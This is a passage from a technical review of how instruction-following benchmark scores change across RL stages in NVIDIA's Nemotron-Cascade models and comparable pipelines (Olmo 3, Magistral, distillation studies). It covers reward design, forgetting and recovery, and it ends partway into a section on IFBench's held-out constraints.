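In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models, nearly all of the recovery in instruction following came from the reward for meeting stated constraints, and later reasoning RL did not measurably undo it. *Nemotron-Cascade* can separate these effects because NVIDIA trained on one kind of reward at a time and published scores after every stage. In the eight-billion-parameter (8B) thinking model, training on preferences lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points, and training on constraints raised it by 37.8. Three later stages of RL, on mathematics, programming and software repair, changed it by less than half a point in total.

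### Six checkpoints of one model

NVIDIA started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. It made a thinking-only model at each size, plus a "unified" 8B model with both thinking and non-thinking modes. All three began with SFT on general requests, mathematics, code and science. Five RL stages followed: RLHF, IF-RL, Math RL, Code RL and SWE RL. In SWE RL (software engineering), the model writes fixes for bugs in real projects, and the reward depends on how closely each fix resembles the one a human wrote.

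These are the scores for the 8B thinking model:

| After | IFEval | IFBench | Arena-Hard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.3 | 23.2 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 45.5 | 23.9 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| IF-RL | 83.3 | 42.1 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| Math RL | 84.7 | 39.8 | 84.0 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| Code RL | 83.1 | 41.8 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 71.0 |
| SWE RL | 83.7 | 41.4 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 71.4 |

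IFEval scores use the strict prompt-level measure, and NVIDIA averaged both IFEval and IFBench scores over eight answers per prompt. The other two models followed the same pattern. NVIDIA measured the unified model's IFEval score with thinking off and its other scores with thinking on.

| After | Unified 8B, IFEval | Unified 8B, IFBench | Unified 8B, Arena-Hard | 14B, IFEval | 14B, IFBench | 14B, Arena-Hard |
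|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.8 | 21.2 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 24.3 | 76.9 |
| RLHF | 50.1 | 24.5 | 90.1 | 56.2 | 25.6 | 93.1 |
| IF-RL | 90.4 | 40.5 | 88.0 | 81.3 | 40.4 | 90.2 |
| Math RL | 92.1 | 40.4 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 41.0 | 89.3 |
| Code RL | 90.7 | 38.1 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 41.0 | 89.8 |
| SWE RL | 90.2 | 40.8 | 87.9 | 81.9 | 41.7 | 89.5 |

With the SFT score as the baseline, the 8B thinking model's recovery fraction after IF-RL is (83.3 − 45.5)/(66.3 − 45.5), or 1.8. IF-RL recovered the 20.8 points the model had lost and added another 17. But that loss came from RLHF, not from reasoning training.

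There may have been no earlier loss to repair. NVIDIA's 14B model scored 69.8 after SFT, about the same as Huan and colleagues' figure for its base model. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have prompted the models differently, but there was no sign of the large drop that Huan and colleagues saw after SFT on mathematics alone. NVIDIA's mixture included 2.8 million general examples alongside several million in mathematics and code. The general examples seem to have been enough to prevent a collapse, but not to improve instruction following much beyond the base model's level.

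### Why preference training hurt IFEval but not IFBench

The RLHF stage ran for 800 to 900 steps. NVIDIA built the reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained it on 82,000 pairs of responses. It scored only the text after the reasoning. The stage improved nearly every benchmark score, but not IFEval. Even mathematics and code scores rose, although NVIDIA had removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts. NVIDIA attributes those gains to less repetition and shorter reasoning, which let the trained model finish within its token limit.

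NVIDIA gives two main reasons for the fall on IFEval. First, the RLHF prompts resemble IFEval's, so RLHF changed the model's behaviour on the kind of request that IFEval tests. Second, the reward model scores replies higher for qualities people like, and these can conflict with a strict constraint. For example, an IFEval prompt may require a reply without commas or entirely in capitals, but such a reply reads badly.

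The conflict between rewards is plausible, and NVIDIA had met it before in Llama-Nemotron, when it had to balance IFEval against Arena-Hard. But if it were the only cause, IFBench scores should have fallen too, and they rose slightly in all three models. Those scores were low but had room to fall. The 8B thinking model lost 31% of its IFEval score, and the same proportional loss would have lowered its IFBench score from 23.2 to about 16, but that score rose to 23.9. Even with a standard error of around 2.5 points, because IFBench has only about 300 prompts, chance would not easily produce a gap of 8 points.

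Overlap between the benchmark prompts and the RLHF prompts could explain the difference, but NVIDIA doesn't measure it for either benchmark. It could check whether IFEval scores fell most on the prompts closest to those in the RLHF data.

Another possible explanation is that the two benchmarks use different types of constraint. Many of IFEval's constraints affect the whole response, such as banning commas or requiring lowercase throughout. An IFBench prompt might require three numbers in the 22nd sentence, which is hard to do but barely affects how the response reads, so a reward model would be unlikely to penalize a response for doing it. This is a guess that scores for each type of constraint would test.

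The shorter reasoning after RLHF probably did not cause the drop in IFEval, because the unified model's score fell by 20.7 points even with thinking off, almost exactly as much as the thinking model's.

IFEval scores can also rise during training with preference rewards, as DeepSeek-R1's did in its final stage. When scores do fall, NVIDIA suggests that a stronger reward model, able to check strict constraints as well as judge quality, would reduce the drop.

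### A reward that ranks only the responses that comply

IF-RL has the opposite weakness. A program that checks for a 300-word limit gives the full reward to a bad summary of 299 words. In early experiments, NVIDIA found that using such a checker as the only reward lowered the preference scores that RLHF had just raised.

For the thinking-only models, NVIDIA therefore combined the two rewards. It first standardised the reward model's scores within each group of responses to the same prompt, using the same formula as for an advantage. It then calculated the reward r for each response as:

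r = 1 + sigmoid(standardised preference score), if the response meets every constraint

r = 0, otherwise

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a response that complies gets a reward between 1 and 2, and one that doesn't gets 0, however good it is otherwise.

Suppose the model writes four responses to a request with a word limit, and the reward model scores them 2, 4, 6 and 8. The responses that scored 4 and 8 exceed the limit.

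| Preference score | Within the limit? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 1.21 | +0.70 |
| 4 | No | 0 | −0.98 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.61 | +1.26 |
| 8 | No | 0 | −0.98 |

Training makes the two compliant responses more likely, especially the better one. The response that the reward model scored highest becomes less likely because it broke the limit. If the two scores had been added without the condition, a high score from the reward model could have outweighed a broken constraint.

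With this reward, the 8B thinking model gained 37.8 points on IFEval and lost 3.6 on Arena-Hard, and the 14B model gained 25.1 and lost 2.9. NVIDIA publishes no scores for the checker-only runs, so we don't know how much this reward improved on the simpler one.

The IFEval gains are partly gains on constraint types the model saw in training. NVIDIA cleaned up 40,000 of the Llama-Nemotron prompts and added 60,000 of its own, all with constraint types from IFEval's list. It also used training data from Pyatkin and colleagues, which has a wider range of constraints, and concentrated that data in the second half of the stage.

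### Training with thinking off and testing with it on

For the unified model, NVIDIA ran RLHF with half of each batch with thinking on and half with it off, then ran IF-RL only with thinking off. The model still scored 85.3 on IFEval with thinking on, slightly higher than the 83.7 of the finished 8B thinking model, which did IF-RL entirely in thinking mode.

The transfer probably happens because the same weights produce the answer in both modes. Keeping to a word limit or adding a postscript depends mostly on how the model writes the final text, and the model can do these things whether or not a reasoning trace comes first. NVIDIA's SFT may have strengthened the link between the modes, because it paired every general prompt with two responses, one with reasoning and one without. Qwen3-32B's thinking-mode score also rose after mode fusion, a stage in which its new training on everyday instructions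 used direct answers.

The transfer wasn't complete, as the unified model scored about 5 points higher with thinking off. It also trained for about 3,000 steps of IF-RL, against about 800 for the 8B thinking model, so the comparison doesn't show that training without thinking is more efficient per step. NVIDIA gives no thinking-mode IFEval score for the unified model before IF-RL. If that score was near the thinking-only model's 45.5, IF-RL without thinking raised it by about 40 points.

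NVIDIA chose this approach to protect the Arena-Hard score, which fell by only 2.1 points. It hypothesizes that a model already trained with RLHF is less likely to write poor responses when it answers directly, and so is less likely to find bad text that satisfies the checker. It reports no experiment testing this.

NVIDIA presents the combined reward as the solution for thinking-only models, while the unified model apparently trained on the constraint checker alone. Its IFEval score still rose by 40.3 points, so a large gain doesn't require adding preferences to the reward.

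### What mathematics and code training did afterwards

IF-RL slightly weakened the 8B thinking model's reasoning, lowering its score by 2.8 points on AIME 2025 and 1.4 on LiveCodeBench. NVIDIA links these losses to shorter reasoning and lower entropy, which means the model's next-token choices became more predictable. Lower entropy gives RL less varied attempts to learn from. NVIDIA ran the next stages at a higher sampling temperature, which makes token choices more varied, and the losses disappeared.

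In Math RL, NVIDIA rewarded only correct final answers and penalized mixing languages. It allowed responses of up to 24,000 tokens at first and 40,000 later. It did not penalize drift from the earlier model, so nothing in the training explicitly protected what the model had learned in IF-RL.

The finished models still followed instructions about as well as they did at the end of IF-RL. IFEval changed by +0.4 points in the 8B thinking model, −0.2 in the unified model and +0.6 in the 14B model, and IFBench changed by −0.7, +0.3 and +1.3 respectively. Over the same stages, the 8B thinking model's AIME 2025 score rose by 9.1 points and its LiveCodeBench score by 5.5, so it clearly learned something from them.

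The 14B model is a weaker test because it gained only one point on AIME and 1.9 on LiveCodeBench. IFEval scores rose during Math RL and fell during Code RL in all three models, by up to 3 points in each direction. NVIDIA attributes such changes to variation between evaluations and to its choice of checkpoints. The matching pattern could reflect a small real effect, or chance could have moved the scores together because all three models answered the same prompts.

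These stages were also short. The 8B thinking model had about 620 steps of RL after IF-RL, compared with the 10,400 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. NVIDIA generated twice as many responses per step, but its run was still far smaller. The result shows that a model can improve substantially in mathematics and code without losing its instruction training, though ten times as much reasoning RL might do more harm.

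### NVIDIA's case that RL stages forget little

NVIDIA offers four reasons why one RL stage should rarely erase another's work:

- The model trains on its own responses, so it keeps producing old behaviours as long as they remain useful.
- RL aims for a higher reward and doesn't force the model to reproduce particular text, so it has less reason to overwrite what already works.
- The rewards for different tasks overlap. Less rambling and fewer errors help in nearly all of them.
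- NVIDIA kept the prompts for each stage distinct and moved from general tasks to specialised ones.

The first two agree with the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, in which RL caused much less forgetting than SFT. The first is less convincing here, because a mathematics problem with no word limit doesn't train the model to keep to one. That skill more likely survived because Math RL hardly changed it.

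NVIDIA qualifies the third reason by noting that forgetting can still occur when two rewards conflict sharply, particularly on similar prompts. Its own RLHF stage is an example. That stage used RL on the model's own responses, yet it lowered the IFEval score by 20 points. On this evidence, what is rewarded matters more than whether the method is RL.

NVIDIA also found direct evidence for keeping mathematics problems out of the RLHF data. When it left them in, the AIME 2025 score dropped by 2%.

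### Chat skills that mathematics training erased

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) found more forgetting in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with RL on chat and mathematics in sequence, starting from base models without SFT. The chat reward came from a reward model and the mathematics reward from checking answers, with about 8,000 prompts for each.

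They measured chat ability by averaging scores on three benchmarks. One of these, WildBench, compares a model's responses with GPT-4's and has a scale from −100 to 100. The Qwen model's average was 47.9 after chat training and 41.0 after mathematics training. The Llama model's average fell from 29.2 to −0.1, mainly because its WildBench score fell from 35.6 to −35.0. Llama also started out much weaker in mathematics. Its mathematics average rose from 5.0 to 36.0, while Qwen's rose from 54.8 to 60.4.

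More mathematics training lowered the chat average further. Cai and colleagues gave another copy of the Qwen model twice as much chat training, which brought its chat average to 50.7. That average fell to 47.2 after two passes through the mathematics data and to 40.3 after four. The last two passes didn't improve the model's mathematics.

These results seem to conflict with NVIDIA's, where Math RL lowered the 8B thinking model's Arena-Hard score by only 2.3 points. The reason may be that Cai and colleagues' models had no SFT and learned to chat through one short RL stage, while NVIDIA's had first trained on millions of general examples. DeepSeek's checkpoints fit this explanation, since their IFEval scores fell after reasoning RL only when no SFT came first. No one has tested it by running the same sequence with and without SFT.

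The study is also mainly about chat quality. The average of IFEval and IFBench barely changed during mathematics training, from 25.9 to 24.4 for Qwen and from 20.4 to 21.3 for Llama. Neither model had been through IF-RL at that point, so there was little instruction-following training to undo.

Cai and colleagues added IF-RL as a third stage for Qwen, after chat and then mathematics, with a reward equal to the share of constraints met. It raised the instruction-following average from 24.4 to 39.2, left the mathematics score almost unchanged and lowered the chat score from 41.0 to 31.5. NVIDIA saw the same conflict between a constraint checker and human preferences, but used a combined reward to limit it, which Cai and colleagues did not.

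With mathematics first and chat second, instruction following reached only 26.2 after the same last stage, and the mathematics score fell from 60.0 to 0.9. A drop that large may mean that the model stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that apparent forgetting on one reasoning benchmark mostly reflected whether the response contained the line the scoring program looked for.

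### Mixing the rewards instead

Training on everything at once avoids the question of order but creates another problem. Each task produces a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to improve at that task, and two tasks can pull in opposing directions. Cai and colleagues' method, Modular Gradient Surgery, looks for such conflicts separately in each component of the network, such as the attention block of one layer. If the gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict (their dot product is negative), it removes from g₁ the part that opposes g₂:

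g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

It does the same for g₂ and adds the results. Suppose a component has two weights, the mathematics gradient is (1, 0) and the chat gradient is (−1, 1). Adding them directly gives (0, 1), which makes no progress on mathematics. The correction changes them to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their sum, (0.5, 1.5), helps with both tasks.

When Qwen was trained on mathematics and chat, the method raised its chat average to 50.6, from 38.0 with ordinary mixing, and its mathematics average to 60.0, from 58.9. Qwen's benefit nearly vanished when Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third task. Its overall average was 45.0 with the method and 44.6 without it. Its instruction-following averages were 33.7 and 33.2, both well below the 39.2 from the sequence that ended with IF-RL. Llama's instruction-following average rose more, from 25.4 to 30.0.

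### How much the order matters

Cai and colleagues recommend chat before mathematics because chat training raised entropy and mathematics training lowered it. A model trained on mathematics first ended 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained only on chat. NVIDIA reached a similar order by experiment. It initially tried Math RL and Code RL before RLHF, but found that a model already trained with RLHF started out better at mathematics and needed fewer steps.

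Order can matter even among reasoning tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports an average accuracy of about 70% after RL on logic, then mathematics, then science, but about 56% after the reverse order. In *ACLArena* (2026), a model was trained in turn on mathematics, search, online shopping and instruction following. During the shopping stage, its AIME score dropped from 23.3 to 6.0 and its score on a search-based question-answering test fell from 45.2 to 14.6. The question-answering score then recovered to 33.5 during the instruction-following stage. By contrast, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds little forgetting when agents train on a series of environments, though order still affected their performance in new ones. So NVIDIA's result holds for its own sequence of tasks, and a different sequence could have given worse results.

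### Nemotron-Cascade 2 puts IF-RL first

In the first Cascade project, NVIDIA also tried IF-RL before RLHF on the unified model and got "much worse results", but it gives no scores. Three months later, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adopted that order in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* for a new NVIDIA model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

They give two reasons for running IF-RL early. First, IF-RL can lower preference scores, which their new form of RLHF can then restore with a negligible effect on instruction following. Second, an early IF-RL stage produces a checkpoint that follows instructions very well and can later serve as a teacher.

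Yang and colleagues ran IF-RL for about 180 steps with thinking on, because this gave higher scores on instruction-following benchmarks. They left out the reward model, since later stages would restore the preference scores. They then ran about 70 steps of RL on science questions, tool use and structured output. Finally, they used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on every token of the model's own responses. The smaller Qwen3 models were trained with the same method.

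Each token's advantage is the log of the teacher's probability for it minus the log of the model's own. If the teacher gives a token 60% and the model gave it 30%, the advantage is ln(0.6/0.3), or +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10% and the model gave it 40%, the advantage is −1.39.

The teachers were three earlier checkpoints of the same model: one from after the first two RL stages, one that had been through RLHF, and the original SFT checkpoint, which was the teacher for mathematics. Using the SFT checkpoint suggests that the early RL stages had weakened the model's mathematical ability somewhat. In this pipeline, distillation restored reasoning after instruction training, the reverse of the usual account, in which later stages restore instruction following lost during reasoning training.

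Distillation worked faster than RLHF. On the harder prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RLHF from the same checkpoint raised it to 80.7. Distillation can cause forgetting too if the model learns subjects one after another. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, which trained a model on five subjects in turn, adding a penalty for drifting from its own earlier version raised the final average by 3.8 points. Yang and colleagues used all three teachers in a single stage, which avoids this problem.

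RLHF came next, and it differed from the first project's in several ways. The reward model reasoned about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them, a penalty discouraged drift from the earlier model, and the stage lasted only 25 to 30 steps instead of 800 or more. Any of these differences could explain why RLHF no longer damaged instruction following, and Yang and colleagues don't isolate their effects. They ran RLHF in thinking mode only, because running it in both modes, as NVIDIA had done for the first unified model, caused a drop in instruction following that they couldn't fully reverse.

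Yang and colleagues publish no IFEval scores for any stage. They report 83.1 on IFBench after IF-RL and 82.9 for the finished model, a difference far smaller than the sampling error of about 2 points. They say the score improved during the second RL stage but give no figures for that stage or the ones after it, so readers could not detect a fall during RLHF followed by a recovery.

The stable IFBench score is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning RL than the first project's results are, because Nemotron-Cascade 2 had no separate Math RL stage and its Code RL lasted only 22 steps.

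## Do other models and controlled experiments show the same recovery?

Most other open pipelines don't clearly show a later stage repairing a loss, either because their developers avoided the loss or because no score from the low point is available. In controlled experiments, however, researchers have trained models on new material until their IFEval scores fell, then recovered between a third and four-fifths of the loss by training each model to match an earlier version of itself.

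### Reasoning RL with nothing to repair

Mistral trained Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, a model that already followed instructions well, with RL on mathematics and code alone. According to *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report, the AIME 2024 score rose from 26.8 to 73.6 while the IFEval score went from 86.8 to 87.4. Mistral used its own corrected version of IFEval, so the two IFEval scores can be compared with each other but not with other developers' scores.

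R1 and Qwen3 have no such comparison. Magistral also helps show whether results from small, short RL runs carry over to large models. Mistral let responses grow to about 32,000 tokens before penalising their length, and it didn't penalise drift from the starting model. If Mistral's version of IFEval has about as many prompts as the public one, the result is still consistent with a loss of up to 3 points.

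The reward may have partly protected instruction following. A response received no reward unless it put its reasoning inside tags and its final answer in a box or a code block. It received a small bonus if the reasoning and the answer were in the language of the problem. The system prompt also asked for a self-contained summary after the reasoning, whereas R1-Zero tended to give a bare answer. Every mathematics problem therefore came with a few instructions. But the model's earlier instruction training could explain the result just as well.

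Mistral trained the smaller Magistral model with SFT on reasoning traces before RL, and 10% of the SFT examples were general ones, included to protect other abilities. Mistral's before-and-after table covers only the larger model, so we can't tell whether 10% was enough.

### Olmo 3 trains instruction following at every stage

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives scores after each training stage for thinking models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. After SFT, Ai2 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. The last stage was RL on a roughly equal mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. Olmo 3 therefore had no separate reasoning RL stage that could damage instruction following before a later stage restored it.

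| Model and stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 77.9 | 30.0 | 43.9 | 57.6 |
| 7B, DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 | 62.7 |
| 7B, RL | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| 32B, SFT | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 | 66.2 |
| 32B, DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 | 70.7 |
| 32B, RL for 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 | 72.5 |
| 32B, RL for 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 78.1 |

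Both instruction-following scores fell after DPO and rose after RL, in both models. The drops are small enough to be due to chance, and another table in the same report lists the 32B model's IFEval loss as 1.4 points instead of 3.3. RL then added 12.3 points to the 7B model and 8.4 to the 32B model, far more than either had lost. Some of that gain is on constraints the models had trained on, because Ai2 took part of its RL constraints from IFEval's list.

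Ai2 also checked whether the DPO stage did lasting harm. It ran 1,000 steps of RL on the 7B model with and without DPO first, and the final IFEval scores were 82.3 with DPO and 82.8 without it. The two runs used slightly different prompts, because Ai2 removed those that were easy for each starting model. The comparison still suggests that a small earlier loss doesn't matter after RL, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and NVIDIA don't provide a similar ablation of a whole stage.

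The SFT stage may explain why there was so little to repair. About 16% of the 32B model's 2.25 million SFT examples were about following precise instructions, compared with 0.17% for Llama-Nemotron. QwQ-32B generated the responses, and Ai2 kept only those that passed a checking program. In Ai2's tests, OpenThinker3-7B, which had only SFT on reasoning data, scored 51.7 on IFEval, against 77.9 for the 7B Olmo model after SFT, though the two did about equally well on AIME 2024. They had different base models, so the IFEval gap can't be attributed entirely to the SFT data.

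Smaller experiments better isolate the effect of the training data. Ai2 fine-tuned its previous model, OLMo 2, on 100,000 mixed examples, then repeated the training with a different kind of example added each time. The IFEval score was 61.7 with the basic mixture, 54.0 with extra mathematics, 57.3 with extra code and 74.1 with extra instruction following. These models answered directly, so the losses from mathematics and code again occurred without long reasoning.

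But reasoning SFT can also prepare a model well for later training. When Ai2 trained a 7B model to answer directly, it compared versions with and without an earlier round of thinking SFT. The model scored 84.7 on IFEval with thinking SFT and 81.0 without it. Many of the thinking examples were about following instructions, so this doesn't show that mathematics traces alone would help.

Olmo 3's training also showed a conflict between following constraints and satisfying preferences. RL on IFEval-type prompts alone raised IFEval scores, while AlpacaEval scores fell. Ai2 reports that the full mixture, in which a language model judged the chat responses, kept both high. In the longer 32B run, however, the AlpacaEval score fell back to its post-SFT level, so mixing the rewards seems to have reduced the conflict but not eliminated it.

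### QwQ-32B had the right stages but lacks the scores

Alibaba trained QwQ-32B in the order the usual account of repair describes. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ-32B is an efficient reasoning model*, training began with RL on mathematics and programming, using an accuracy checker and a server that ran the code. A short RL stage for general abilities followed, using a general reward model and some rule-based checks. Qwen reports that this second stage improved instruction following without a significant drop in mathematics or coding.

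Alibaba Cloud makes a similar claim about instruction following but gives no before-and-after scores. The finished model scored 83.9 on IFEval, but that score alone doesn't show how much the short stage contributed or whether the first stage had weakened instruction following. *Olmo 3* reports that the developers of SmolLM3, a small open model, used SFT and DPO but no RL, so SmolLM3 provides no evidence on whether RL restores instruction following.

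### Rewards without a stronger judge

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, used RL to try to improve instruction following in finished reasoning models. A program can check a word limit but not whether a passage sounds like Shakespeare, so developers usually ask a stronger model to judge constraints of the second kind. Ren and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of using a stronger model.

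Ren and colleagues took 3,000 simple requests and added up to five constraints to each, one at a time. For example, one version might ask for 50 words about London, and the next might also ask for the style of Shakespeare. Only the response to the second version is likely to have that style, so the two responses give one positive and one negative example of the style constraint without anyone having to judge them. Ren and colleagues trained a small classifier on such pairs to estimate the probability that a response meets a given constraint.

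The reward is the average score across the constraints in the prompt. Programs score the constraints they can check as 0 or 1, and the classifier's probability is the score for the rest. A response that keeps to its word limit, misses a required keyword and gets 0.8 for style would earn (1 + 0 + 0.8)/3, or 0.6. The shorter versions of each request also served as easier practice. RL ran for 260 steps, with mathematics and science problems mixed in to protect reasoning.

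The method still relied on a stronger model, GPT-4o, to write the constraints. As a judge, the classifier was about 100 times faster than QwQ-32B but agreed less with human rankings. On 50 groups of responses, its rank correlation with the human order was 0.61, compared with 0.73 for QwQ-32B.

The table gives strict prompt-level scores for IFEval. According to Ren and colleagues, the constraints tested in ComplexBench and Collie differ entirely from those in training.

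| Model | IFEval, before | IFEval, after | ComplexBench, before | ComplexBench, after | Collie, before | Collie, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 38.1 | 54.0 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.7 | 65.8 | 55.2 | 60.7 | 25.2 | 27.0 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 74.9 | 83.5 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 36.9 | 37.1 |

All the scores rose, but they rose much less on tests not used in training. Reasoning held up fairly well in the 7B model, whose average over six other benchmarks stayed at 52.0, though it lost 2.7 points on AIME 2025. When Ren and colleagues used the classifier without the checking programs, the 7B model's Collie score ended at 20.1, lower than before training.

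None of these three models has a score from before its reasoning training, but a fourth model by Ren and colleagues does. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used SFT on reasoning traces that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for 1,361 prompts with constraints, and then applied the same RL. The model's IFEval score went from 71.5 to 71.9 after SFT and to 83.7 after RL. FollowBench, another test of multiple constraints, showed a loss that IFEval did not. The score there fell from 55.1 to 49.4 after SFT and rose only to 52.7 after RL, a recovery fraction of 0.58.

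### Distilling a model from its earlier self

IF-RL can raise a score without restoring the model's earlier behavior. On-policy distillation comes closer to literal restoration when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. Nemotron-Cascade 2 used it this way among its own checkpoints, and the procedure here is the same. The student, the model in training, generates a response. The teacher only scores each token, using the same log ratio of probabilities, and the student generates new responses after each update.

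Suppose a request forbids commas, but the student writes one after giving it a probability of 30%. If the teacher gives that comma a probability of 0.1%, the comma's advantage is ln(0.001/0.3), or −5.7. This penalizes the comma directly, whereas in IF-RL the model would need many responses to learn which tokens broke the rule. Distillation also needs no program to check responses, but it doesn't train the student to outperform the teacher.

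Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) tests this method on Qwen3-8B. The lab wanted an assistant that could answer questions about its internal documents. Training on the documents alone cut the model's IFEval score from 85% to 45%. Mixing in 30% chat data, with responses sampled from Qwen3-8B itself, kept the score at 79%, but no proportion of chat data preserved it fully. The lab then distilled the 79% model on a public set of chat and instruction prompts, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The IFEval score rose to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

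This was a mild test, since the restored model had lost 6 points rather than 40. The lab also found that SFT on samples of Qwen3-32B's own output lowered its IFEval score. The lab's explanation is that each batch changes the model slightly, so the fixed samples no longer match what it would write. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by collecting new responses from the student while the teacher stays fixed.

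In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried to repair larger losses in two models. One had undergone SFT on role-play conversations from novels. The other, II-Medical-8B, had undergone SFT and RL on medical reasoning, so it is the closest of these cases to a reasoning model. They trained each model with two teachers, the original general model and the specialised one, so that it could recover old abilities and keep the new ones.

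The two teachers tended to push the weights in opposing directions, so Chen, Ou and colleagues alternated three updates from the general teacher with one from the specialist. They also concentrated on the responses where student and teacher differed most, and doubled the general teacher's signal on these. Training took 120 steps.

| What lowered the score | IFEval, original | IFEval, after the loss | IFEval, after distillation | Recovered |
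|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents and chat | 85 | 79 | 83 | 67% |
| Role-play SFT | 83.2 | 67.7 | 80.4 | 82% |
| Medical SFT and RL | 84.7 | 49.0 | 59.9 | 31% |

If each score has the sampling error of 541 independent prompts, the three fractions have standard errors of about 33, 14 and 7 percentage points. The first is so large because the loss was small. The other two are small enough to show that the role-play model recovered a larger share than the medical one.

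The simpler form of distillation, which mixes both teachers in every update, recovered 77% of the role-play loss and none of the medical loss. SFT on the teachers' responses recovered 54% of the role-play loss and also none of the medical loss. The repair preserved specialist skills, with the medical model's score on a set of exam questions falling only from 86.2 to 85.8.

### Was the ability suppressed or relearned?

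If a model regains its score within a hundred steps, earlier training may have only suppressed its ability to follow instructions, or it may have erased the ability and the model relearned it quickly because rules such as "no commas" are easy to learn.

On-policy distillation can be very fast even when the student has nothing to recover, so speed alone can't show whether a model is recovering an earlier ability. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL for 70 steps, then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the trained model's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, although it had never had the RL training.

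The best evidence for suppression is that Qwen3-32B met far more of its constraints on MathIF when Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint just before the answer, without changing the model's weights. Ren and colleagues describe a milder version of the same problem in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When asked for a short, comma-free poem about a cat, the model mainly produced its thinking process before RL and wrote the poem after it. The model could probably already write a poem before RL, but had stopped providing one when asked.

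The role-play result also points towards suppression. Chen, Ou and colleagues sampled their 10,000 general prompts proportionally from a public NVIDIA dataset that is about 81% science and related subjects, 8% mathematics, 7% code and 3% chat. A few hundred chat prompts would be poor material for relearning 25 kinds of constraint. More likely, role-play training taught the model to answer everything in character, and almost any ordinary prompts were enough to undo that habit.

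The same mixture did much less for the medical model, recovering 81% of its loss on one version of LiveCodeBench but only 31% on IFEval. Medical training may have erased more of the ability to follow instructions, or the ability may have been intact and science questions may rarely have required it. Both explanations predict the same scores, and more chat prompts might have raised the IFEval score in either case.

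Studies of what changes inside the model offer at most suggestive evidence of recovery. *MulDimIF* (2025) trained models with RL on 7,906 prompts containing constraints and traced the gains mainly to the attention modules, the parts of the network that control which earlier tokens influence the next one. Its analysis suggests that the models became more sensitive to the constraints in the prompt. This is consistent with a model that could already meet a constraint but gave it too little weight, though a model learning the skill for the first time would also need to attend to the instruction.

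*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) has evidence for both readings. It finds that successful distillation mostly increases agreement between student and teacher on a small set of tokens to which both already assign high probability, which suggests a shift between behaviours the student can already produce. But it also finds that the teacher must offer abilities beyond what the student has seen in training. An earlier version of the same model would be unlikely to meet this requirement unless later training had removed some of its abilities.

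A better test would give the same repair training to two models, one that lost the ability and one that never had it. If the first improves much faster, some of the ability survived. Researchers could also train on half of the constraint types and test on the other half. The untrained types should recover along with the trained ones if the ability was suppressed, but mostly stay lost if the model has to relearn it. Results for individual prompts would also help, since a model that has recovered an old ability should tend to pass the same prompts as before.

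DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B would be a good model to test because it scores about 12 points lower on IFEval than its parent, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the weights of both are public. Researchers could distil it from that parent on ordinary requests without constraints, then measure how many of the 12 points it regains. Because the parent has no thinking mode, the parent should score only the tokens after the reasoning.

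## Do the gains reach kinds of constraint that were not trained?

IF-RL improves instruction following on constraint types that a model never trained on. However, the model gains a smaller share of the possible improvement on these types than on trained ones, and some of the gain comes from responses that meet the constraint but neglect the request. Most of the evidence comes from IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues built because they suspected that many models had learned little beyond IFEval's 25 constraint types.

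### How IFBench separates training from testing

Pyatkin and colleagues gathered constraints that users had tried on language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept those that a Python function could check and split them into 58 types for testing and 29 for training. The test constraints include ending every sentence with an emoji, keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and using only words whose length is a prime number.

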